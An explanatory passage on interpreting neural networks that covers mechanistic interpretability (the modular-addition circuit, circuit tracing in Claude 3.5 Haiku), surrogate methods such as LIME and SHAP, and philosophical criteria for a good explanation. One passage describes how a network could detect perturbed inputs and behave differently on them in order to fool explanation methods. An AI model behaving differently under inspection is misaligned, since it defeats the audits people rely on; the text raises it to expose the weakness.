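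Evidence for this account comes from several parts of the network. The weights that represent the input numbers are significant at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights between the 512 units and the output reduce almost entirely to ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues measured what the units send along those ten patterns, the formulas for the point a + b accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation.

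They also found that removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95 percent of frequencies slightly improved it. A surrogate fitted to the outputs could not have predicted either result. The obvious surrogate, the rule "add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more", has nearly perfect fidelity but contains no frequencies to remove.

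The mechanistic explanation is also an approximation. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues substituted this sum for the real scores, the network's loss (its measured error) on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The sum is therefore an idealization of the network that performs the task better than the network itself. Like the ideal gas law, it leaves out details that make almost no difference to the answers, but calculating the exact scores would require those details.

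Knowing the circuit also helped explain how training had produced it. The network got its training pairs right early on but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 rounds of training, when its accuracy on them quickly rose to almost 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Nanda and colleagues followed the key frequencies through training and found that the circuit had been growing steadily before the improvement, though the network's answers to new pairs had shown little sign of it. The improvement came as training removed what the network had memorized.

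Other networks add differently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method the "clock", found networks that use an alternative they called the "pizza", and showed that one network can run several methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same task. An explanation of how one network adds therefore needs to be checked before it is applied to another.

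Researchers can also miss a mechanism by describing a network in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested that their method was too messy to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to analyzing the networks with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the networks turn out to convert multiplication into addition.

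Multiplication modulo 7 is a smaller case, in which every nonzero number is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 directly gives 12, which also leaves 5.

Kästner and Crook expect that researchers can invent the right concepts for a network when they lack them. In this example, mathematicians already had the concept, so it only modestly supports that optimism.

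### Four requirements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks. These have four properties:

- They are model-level, meaning that they explain the network itself and not a larger system built around it, such as a chatbot that also uses search tools.
- They are ontic, meaning that they refer to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
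- They are causal-mechanistic, meaning that they follow the process from input to output without gaps.
- They are falsifiable, meaning that a test could show them to be wrong.

The bank's decision tree meets two of the requirements. It is model-level because it is about the network's decisions, and it is falsifiable because a new application can prove it wrong, just as Maya's second refusal disproved the savings rule. But it is not ontic, because its branches need not correspond to anything in the network, and it is not causal-mechanistic, because it doesn't describe what happens between the application and the decision. LIME does slightly better on the last point, since its weights can show how the output responds to the input, but they also leave out the steps in between.

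The definition also excludes explanations that rely on a language model's written reasoning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count these as system-level explanations because the text comes from running the network repeatedly.

They also define faithfulness more precisely. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own activity at each layer.

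The words "to the extent that" make explanatory faithfulness a matter of degree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They accept that the right precision depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who must guarantee that a network is safe needs more detail than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

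Identifying a part's role also takes more than labeling it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Harding for when a pattern of activity represents something. Suppose an engineer thinks a pattern in the bank's network represents living in the north. First, the pattern should carry that information, so the engineer can tell from it whether an applicant lives in the north. Second, the network should use the information, so removing the pattern changes its decisions. Third, the pattern should be able to misrepresent, so inserting it while the network processes an application from the south makes the network treat the applicant as a northerner.

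### A replacement for part of a language model

Language models are harder to analyze than the addition network because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is that the models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for "features", patterns of activity that each stand for something people can recognize.

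*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method used in Anthropic's study of the sentence about Dallas. The method combines a surrogate with a mechanistic explanation. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each word. The researchers keep the attention layers and replace the MLP layers.

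The replacement is a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the same information as the MLP layers and learns to reproduce their outputs using features of its own. Its training minimizes

(the squared difference between its outputs and the MLP layers' outputs) + λ · (a penalty for using many features).

The second term plays the same role as the complexity penalty in LIME. It leads the transcoder to use only around a hundred features at each word, although it may have millions. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had 30 million features.

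Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a language model runs with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in 50 percent of cases. That is low for a surrogate, but the test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher.

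To study a particular prompt, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original model. They add an error term equal to the MLP layer's real output minus the transcoder's version. If a layer's output is 10 and the features produce 7, the error term is 3.

With these error terms added, the replacement exactly reproduces the original's output for that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. They represent whatever the features failed to capture, and nothing in the replacement explains where they come from.

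The replacement's output can differ from the layer's when the input changes. Suppose a new prompt raises the layer's output from 10 to 14 but the features' output only from 7 to 8. With the error term still at 3, the replacement gives 11 instead of 14. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to an approximation that is exact at one point and diverges from the original further away. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two respond when disturbed.

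The researchers then draw a graph of how the features affect one another. Because they have frozen everything else, each direct effect is a simple product, the activity of one feature times a fixed weight:

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t).

The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program prunes it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, but also reduces the amount of behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so people label the features and group similar ones by hand.

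### Checking the graph on the original

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. One uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Others estimate the size of the answer, and together the paths give 95.

The researchers tested this on the original model by reversing the activity of chosen features. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, but the last digit was the one you get from adding 9 and 9. When they reversed the features for the approximate size of the numbers, the path for the last digit was unaffected. This is good evidence that the original model handles the two separately. A surrogate fitted to the model's answers would have been the ordinary rule for addition, which has no separate paths.

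By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report that such experiments generally agree with their graphs, with some deviations.

The experiments also froze the attention patterns, so they could not show how a change would have affected which words the model drew information from. In another example, the model completes the acronym for an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The graph can therefore show what information reached a word, but not why the model moved it there.

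### Opening the network or building a scaffold

The replacement model is a scaffold as defined here. It is separate from the language model, researchers built it to learn about the language model, and removing it leaves the language model unchanged.

The transcoder also has the main weakness of other surrogates, though on a smaller scale, because it learns from the MLP layers' inputs and outputs. If Network A and its six-unit copy were each an MLP layer in a language model, they would provide the same training data, so the transcoder would not reflect any difference between them. It describes how the layers work together but only imitates what happens inside each one.

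A decision tree imitates the whole network at once, without describing what happens between input and output. A replacement model imitates the network part by part and keeps its attention patterns, so researchers can test claims about those intermediate steps. Nanda and colleagues went further and examined individual units, but they too replaced the units' exact activity with simpler formulas.

The features are partly a product of the method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, an older relative of the transcoder, assumes in advance that only a few features are active at any moment and that they combine by addition. Researchers posit features and test for them, somewhat as physicists posit particles. Van Fraassen's caution about unobservable things is therefore more relevant to features than to hidden units, which anyone with the weights can inspect.

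The researchers' account of how the network adds 36 + 59 is best described as a model-induced explanation. The graph suggested separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum, and experiments on the original network supported this. Someone could now discard the transcoder and keep the explanation. Claims that researchers have read off a graph but not tested on the original network have less support, since they might be true only of the replacement.

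By 2026 anyone could try the method with the public tool *circuit-tracer*, which draws these graphs, including error terms, and lets users change features to test them. Confidence in the wider programme varies. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

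The same commentary claims that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. The addition examples show that this claim is too strong, though they concern simple tasks. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) give a fairer assessment. They write that the goal is to reverse-engineer whole networks, but that most research so far has dealt with fragments, such as finding where a network represents one concept. Rabiza adds that many stakeholders would need technical training to follow the results, and that some findings may not match any familiar concept.

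### Inside and outside

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post hoc, a label it shares with LIME, so criticism of post hoc methods in general would apply to both. They also note that researchers have not settled which methods count as mechanistic. Probing, which tests whether a network's activity carries certain information, is older than mechanistic interpretability, but researchers now often count it as a mechanistic method.

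Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Researchers who switch off part of a network learn what that part does by watching the network's behaviour. They also need studies of behaviour to find out what needs explaining. Behaviour, especially a network's mistakes, can also be evidence for one proposed mechanism over another before anyone looks inside the network.

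Suppose a language model often gets the last digit of a sum right but the tens digit wrong. That pattern would suggest that the model computes the two digits along separate paths, but it would not show where in the model those paths are.

Williams and colleagues are right about evidence, but the evidence for a claim is different from its subject. A doctor can diagnose a heart defect by listening to the chest, and the diagnosis is still about the heart. Likewise, "this model handles the last digit separately" is a claim about the model's insides even if all the evidence comes from wrong answers. "This model usually gets the last digit right" is a claim about its outputs, even if we look inside the model.

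Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that every network has one true division into parts. A sparse autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the number researchers set, and they have no principled way to choose that number. Many researchers treat this as a fault in the method. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules, and choose the level that suits their question.

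Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree, since they argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, its "ur-explanation", and judge other explanations by how closely they match it. But they also say that the best explanation for a person depends on what that person already knows and wants to do, so the two views are closer in practice than they look. The addition network can be described as five rotations or as 512 units, and both descriptions are correct. Two descriptions conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention, and then an experiment on the network can show that at least one is wrong.

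Surrogate and mechanistic explanations of a network therefore differ partly in kind and partly in degree. This conclusion is the reference's own. Claims about what a network does differ in kind from claims about how it does it, and greater fidelity does not turn the first into the second. The methods differ in degree in how much of the network they imitate, how finely they divide it and how much they leave in error terms.

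The bank's engineer could build a replacement model and find a feature in it for living in the north. The engineer could then make a claim about how the network refused Maya, but that claim would rest only on the replacement model until the engineer removed the feature from the bank's own network and saw the decision change.

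## When a scaffold counts as an explanation

Philosophers have proposed several conditions that an aid should meet before people treat what it shows as an explanation. One condition requires the kind of evidence the engineer would get by testing the bank's own network.

### Evidence for the link

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents, is what stops scientists from understanding the world with an opaque network.

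"Scaffolding Explanations of Deep Neural Networks" compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One sorts photographs of moles into healthy and cancerous. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why one mole needs a biopsy and another doesn't. Another network, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of the disease. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

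The remaining network predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 91 percent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones before birth, but the network's predictions also reflected grooming and how people pose for profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that weak evidence for the link, rather than opacity, limits understanding in these cases, since the mole network is just as opaque as the other two.

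This condition concerns networks and the world. We can adapt it to scaffolds by putting the surrogate in the place of the network and the network in the place of the world. Link uncertainty is then a lack of evidence that the network's outputs depend on the same things as the surrogate's. Sullivan does not make this adaptation, and concedes that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model itself works, which is often what they want a scaffold to explain.

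The adapted condition correctly classifies the savings rule that Maya's bank gave her as showing only how the network could be deciding. The rule matched 95 of 100 decisions, but nobody had tested whether changing an applicant's savings alone would change the decision. Schelling's checkerboard likewise showed only how a city could become segregated, and researchers took years to find even limited evidence that the preferences it modeled cause segregation in real cities. The bank could have tested its rule with one altered application.

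AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a harder case. Boge and Mosig point out that a lot of good evidence connects its predictions to real proteins, yet the network does not reveal the mechanism by which they fold. Surrogates with perfect fidelity have the same limitation. The evidence therefore has to support the particular claim someone draws from the surrogate, and a good overall match may not do that.

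### Harmless omissions

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption had to go. Physicists have kept the ideal gas law for almost two centuries even though its assumptions are false too. Sullivan's SIDEs framework (short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations") offers a way to tell these two kinds of falsehood apart in explanations of AI. It has four steps:

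1. State the purpose of the explanation, such as understanding a decision or getting it reversed.
2. Choose a type of idealization that suits this purpose, and justify the choice.
3. Turn the ideals behind it into a rule that researchers can test.
4. Check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

Sullivan tries this out using Strevens's view that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference. Two possible rules for step 3 are:

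- **Map.** The surrogate e gives the same output as the network b for every input: e(x) = b(x) for all x.
- **Elimination.** Removing any of the features that the method marks as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I. Here X is the full set of features and I is the set of supposedly irrelevant ones.

Researchers can weaken either rule by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

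Sullivan considers a map inadequate by itself because matching outputs does not show which features mattered. This is right if the match covers only realistic applications, in which low savings and a northern address tend to go together. But a surrogate that matched the network on every possible input would have to respond to each feature exactly as the network does.

LIME and SHAP fail the map criterion, since in one comparison even the best method only approached 85 percent agreement with the black box. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly tested the elimination criterion, but other researchers had built classifiers for which both methods hid the most important feature. Both methods therefore probably distort things that do make a difference. These classifiers are weaker evidence than the agreement figures because they were built to deceive, so they show that such failures are possible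 but not how common they are in ordinary networks.

Counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have reversed a decision, are little better. Sullivan argues that they can mislead because a method has to pick a few changes out of many. Their defenders say they cannot be false, since the network itself supplies the answer, but the choice of changes can still hide the main reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's network rejects a 70-year-old's application mainly because of her age, but would have accepted it if she had less debt. If the method lists only changes she can make, it will include paying off debt but not her age. That may be good advice, but as an explanation it hides the discrimination. The SIDEs framework handles this case well because it allows the bank to leave out her age when giving advice, but not when giving the reason for the refusal.

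Even the advice may not work, because if she pays off the debt from her savings, the network may still reject her for having lower savings. Many methods ignore such connections between features, and Sullivan treats this as a further failure when the purpose is to get a decision reversed.

Passing elimination shows that a factor was enough to produce a decision, but not that changing the factor would change the decision, which may have another sufficient cause. Suppose a network rejects any loan applicant who has missed two payments or has no collateral, and an applicant has both problems. An explanation that cites only the lack of collateral passes elimination, because the network would still reject him without the missed payments. But if he finds collateral and reapplies, the network will reject him again because of the missed payments.

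### Predictions that could fail

Boge and Mosig argue that an explanation reached with the help of XAI should make predictions that its rivals exclude. Otherwise it may be a just-so story, like those that critics of evolutionary biology complained about in the 1970s. With enough ingenuity, someone can invent an evolutionary benefit for almost any trait, and can just as easily invent a reason why a network relied on the highlighted part of a picture.

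A good test distinguishes between rival explanations. Lemons prevented scurvy in sailors, but boiled lemon juice often did not. This counted against the idea that any citrus juice works, and it fit the explanation that fresh lemons contain a particular substance, which chemists later identified as vitamin C.

To make this precise, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E:

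power(E, H) = (P(H | E) − P(H | not E)) / (P(H | E) + P(H | not E)).

P(H | E) is the probability of H if E is true, given everything already known. The measure of explanatory power runs from −1, when H perfectly explains the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E.

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the bank's network decides by savings or by address. Maya reapplies with savings of 1,500. The auditor gives a refusal a 95 percent probability if the network decides by address and 5 percent if it decides by savings. The network refuses her, so the probability of the address hypothesis rises from 50 to 95 percent. An acceptance would have lowered it to 5 percent. For this refusal, the explanatory power is (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9 for the address hypothesis and −0.9 for the savings hypothesis. The 95 earlier decisions for which both hypotheses predicted the same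 outcome do not help the auditor choose between them.

Boge and Mosig's best example comes from pharmacology. Researchers trained random forests to predict which chemical compounds act on two biological targets instead of one. Shapley values identified caffeine as an important part of several such compounds. The forests also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, as one would expect if they were relying on it. The researchers then found an earlier study of a different group of caffeine compounds, which could have contradicted the hypothesis that caffeine causes compounds to act on two targets, but supported it because those compounds did so too.

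Boge and Mosig's examples from cancer research are less convincing. One network recognizes tumours in which a fault in DNA repair has left parts of the genome unstable. Its heat maps highlighted mucus-rich areas, which biologists had already linked to these tumours. Boge and Mosig note that the explanation relies almost entirely on prior knowledge, because it makes no new prediction. It may still be true, which is a problem for their condition, because a true explanation that only confirms what experts expected cannot easily meet it.

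In another example, researchers compared a network's activation maps with chemically stained tissue and found that the highlighted areas were cancerous. This counts against the rival hypothesis that the network was responding to bright pixels wherever they occurred. But if tumours tend to be brighter than healthy tissue, the network might be using brightness and still highlight the cancerous areas. Changing the brightness of the images would be a better test, but researchers would have to think of the brightness hypothesis first.

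### Agreement and stability

For most networks, nobody has a correct explanation to compare others with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore propose looking for consistency. Their condition of explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same goal to give nearly the same explanation of a prediction z:

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε.

X(z) and X̂(z) are the explanations from two methods, φ translates one into the format of the other, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference people will tolerate. The argument for this condition goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies." If methods with different weaknesses agree, the result probably does not come from any one method's weaknesses.

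Methods can agree on something false, so Schuster and Boge first require each method to be robust on its own, meaning that it explains similar cases similarly and different cases differently. They regard these conditions as necessary for trusting an explanation but accept that consistency does not guarantee truth.

Different cases should get different explanations, and saliency maps often fail badly at this. In one experiment, researchers compared maps for trained networks with maps for untrained networks with random weights. For most types of map, the two looked strikingly similar, so these maps could hardly be showing what the trained networks had learned.

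The requirement that similar cases get similar explanations is harder to defend. Network A from the discussion of surrogates computes 2x − y at (1.49, 1.49) and 6 − 3y at (1.51, 1.51). Its outputs there are almost the same, 1.49 and 1.47, but the first depends on both x and y and the second only on y. An accurate method has to explain these neighbouring points quite differently, so it fails the requirement. A method that gave both points a blend of the two explanations would meet the requirement but be wrong about both.

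Schuster and Boge leave the tolerances to context, so they could allow an exception here. But to justify the exception, someone would have to know that the network changes abruptly between the two points, which an explanation was supposed to reveal.

### Truth within stated limits

Oh proposes "bounded factivity", which requires an explanation to be true within openly stated limits. Researchers must then test the explanation against evidence. Oh argues that all science uses simplified models, and that these are safe as long as people know where they depart from the truth.

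In Oh's main example, researchers used AI to study pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. The explanation methods showed that the best model relied more on nerves and other hormone-producing cells than on beta cells, which make insulin and are central to standard accounts of the disease. The methods also highlighted fat cells. The researchers found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to the nearest fat cells in patients with diabetes, even after allowing for age, sex and body mass. They also reported limitations, such as the difficulty of outlining structures in the images.

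This is a good way to study the pancreas, which is Oh's main concern, but it provides less support for a claim about the network. The measurements confirm that the distance differs between patients and other people, but the network may have used something else that varies with the distance. To test this, researchers would have to change the distance in the images and see whether the output changed.

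Stating a claim's limits can also make it true without making it explanatory. An example is the claim that a tree agrees with the network on 95 percent of applications. Oh admits that bounded factivity is not yet a set of measurable criteria and leaves open which limits are sufficient.

The limits can be stated exactly, at least for small ReLU networks. The surrogate 2x − y matches Network A wherever x + y is at most 3 and y is at most 2x, which includes every point within about 0.45 of (1, 1). It matches Network B wherever x + y is at most 3, x is at least 0 and y is at most x + 3, which includes every point within about 0.7 of (1, 1). Because the same formula has different limits for each network, readers can't work out the limits from the formula alone.

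### Ranking the candidates

Several explanations may meet these conditions. Two research teams explained how a network does a particular algorithmic task, and both explanations looked valid but described incompatible mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites this as a reason to rank explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

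"Scaffolding Explanations of Deep Neural Networks" requires an explanation to be valid first, which means meeting the four requirements for mechanistic explanations described earlier. Sorting a network's inputs into clusters and describing a typical member of each is not a valid explanation, because it leaves out the causal steps. A complete record of every calculation the network performs for an input is valid, but it is still a bad explanation because it is as complicated as the network.

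Among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to three virtues. Simplicity is one. Another is fruitfulness, or success with data that nobody had when they came up with the explanation. The last is being hard to vary, which they define with the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E).

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if the explanation E is true, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

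The bank's savings rule does badly on all three. The bank would have to lengthen it with five exceptions to fit all 100 decisions. Even then, it wrongly predicts that the network will accept Maya once she has saved 1,500. The rule "Refuse anyone from the north" fits all 100 decisions without exceptions and correctly predicts the outcome of her second application.

Neither rule is valid by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, because neither mentions the network's parts. Using the virtues to rank surrogates is therefore an adaptation, and it can favor the wrong explanation. For example, the network that adds numbers modulo 113 does so by rotating points around circles. The ordinary rule for addition accounts for the network's answers more simply and just as accurately, and it predicts new answers equally well. If researchers compared the two on these virtues alone, they would prefer the ordinary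 rule even when asking how the network adds. They have to rule out explanations that don't answer their question before ranking the rest.

There are also several ways to measure simplicity, and they can favour different explanations. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to use as few active features as possible, which can lead them to split one feature into many narrower ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring simplicity by the length of the whole description avoids this.

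### Where the conditions conflict

A robustness test can favor methods that agree only because they share a flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed about photographs in the study by Krishna and colleagues, but both methods alter an input many times and fit a simple model to the results. Suppose a dishonest bank builds a network that detects most randomly altered applications because they look unrealistic. The network bases its decisions on savings for those applications and on address for real ones. LIME and KernelSHAP could then both wrongly rank savings as the most important factor. The danger is real, since Sullivan reports that attacks designed to fool SHAP also worked on LIME. Changing only the address on a real application might still expose the bank, because the altered application would still look real.

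Disagreement between methods can also be useful. Chemists use two models of how atoms bond that make incompatible assumptions, because each is better for some purposes. Sullivan suggests treating LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations the same way, as partial models that together show more than any one of them. Schuster and Boge instead see disagreement between methods as a reason to distrust them.

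The two views are compatible if the methods answer different questions, because Schuster and Boge apply their condition only to methods with the same goal. But it is hard to tell whether methods answer different questions. For example, people can mistake the gradient and Gradient × Input for rival answers to the same question. Sullivan also warns that there is no agreed way to combine conflicting explanations, and that several at once may overwhelm people. The approach may therefore suit engineers auditing a network more than it suits applicants.

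Accuracy and stated limits conflict with simplicity, because each exception makes an explanation longer. The conflict is easiest to see in compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is above some minimum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that researchers want the proven minimum to be as close as possible to the network's real accuracy and the proof to be quick to check, but improving one usually worsens the other. A better explanation allows a better combination of the two. How much accuracy to give up for simplicity still depends on the explanation's purpose.

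### One surrogate, three questions

The surrogate 2x − y, fitted near (1, 1), shows how much the verdict depends on the question. This example is not in the source of the conditions, so the verdicts are this reference's own.

Suppose someone asks why Network A or Network B outputs 1 at (1, 1), and wants to know how nearby outputs depend on the inputs. The surrogate correctly predicts that raising y to 1.1 will lower either network's output to 0.9. A rival surrogate that ignored y would predict no change. LIME with narrow sampling and the gradient both give x a weight of 2 and y a weight of −1. The surrogate omits the unit ReLU(x + y − 3), but that unit is inactive near this point. On the interventionist account, the surrogate therefore explains the output, although a strict mechanist would say it only describes how the output varies.

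At (2, 2), the surrogate 2x − y is wrong about both networks because the unit it omits is active there. The surrogate 6 − 3y gives the correct output. Methods applied at (1, 1) would still agree on 2x − y, but they all depend only on the area around (1, 1), so their agreement is no evidence about (2, 2).

The surrogate doesn't show which hidden units produced the output. Someone might add the claim that a single unit computes 2x − y, which is true of Network A and false of Network B. Switching off units can test that claim, but the surrogate doesn't imply it, so anyone who inferred it from the surrogate would be right about Network A only by luck.

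| Condition | Why this output near (1, 1)? | What happens at (2, 2)? | Which hidden units did the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the link | Passes: changing x and y has the predicted effects | Fails: the networks give 0, not 2 | Fails: outputs alone cannot identify the units |
| Harmless omissions | Passes: the omitted unit is inactive | Fails: the omitted unit changes the output | Fails: the surrogate omits the units in question |
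| Testability | Passes, and the prediction is right | Passes, but the prediction is wrong | Fails, unless someone adds a claim about units |
| Robustness | Passes: LIME and the gradient agree | Misleads: methods applied at (1, 1) still agree | Misleads: methods that use only outputs agree on networks that work differently |
| Bounded factivity | Passes within about 0.45 of (1, 1) for Network A and 0.7 for Network B | Fails: the point is outside the limits | Fails: the limits concern outputs only |
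| Explanatory virtues | Simpler than the full calculation and just as accurate here | Less accurate than 6 − 3y | Not a candidate, since it names no parts |

The result in the robustness row depends on how people compare networks. Schuster and Boge say that a good method should explain different networks differently, and suggest that comparing the networks' outputs will usually be enough to tell whether they differ. Network A and its six-unit copy are the same network by that measure, so LIME is right to treat them alike. Schuster and Boge add that some cases may call for a measure that takes a network's architecture into account. A question about hidden units clearly calls for such a measure, and LIME fails by it.

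### Useful simplification and oversimplification

Knoks and Raleigh leave open how to tell a useful simplification of a network from an oversimplification when nobody knows how the network works. They do not think reports from laypeople could settle this.

The proposed conditions solve much of the problem for questions about inputs and outputs. An auditor can run a network on altered inputs without knowing anything about its hidden units. Stating the purpose of an explanation, as Sullivan recommends, narrows down which omissions could matter. Looking for predictions on which rival explanations disagree, as Boge and Mosig recommend, shows which inputs to try. One well-chosen application is enough to refute the bank's savings rule.

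But running the network on some inputs cannot show exactly where a simplification stops working. Suppose an engineer adds three hidden units to Network A:

100·ReLU(x − 1.11) − 200·ReLU(x − 1.12) + 100·ReLU(x − 1.13).

Together they add nothing unless x is between 1.11 and 1.13, and they add 1 when x is 1.12. An auditor who tries x = 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2 will find that 2x − y fits perfectly. But at (1.12, 1), the surrogate gives 1.24 and the new network gives 2.24.

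Anyone with the weights could find this spike without understanding the network, by using a program to work out where each unit switches on. But when the exact limits are too narrow to be useful, people need wider limits that allow some errors, and they have to judge which errors matter.

The conditions show that a surrogate is not enough to answer questions about hidden units, but they don't make the answers easier to find. To find out whether "one unit computes 2x − y" oversimplifies Network B, researchers have to examine the network's internals, which already shows them how it works.

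The problem remains unsolved for omissions that nobody suspects. A test can only rule out rivals that someone has thought of, and agreement between methods is a poor substitute when the methods miss the same things. Knoks and Raleigh make a similar point about testing whether a network is reliable under different conditions, since it is unclear which conditions to vary.

A surrogate's mistakes can suggest where to look for a better explanation. For example, a list of the five applicants the savings rule got wrong, with their addresses, would have pointed to the real reason Maya was refused.
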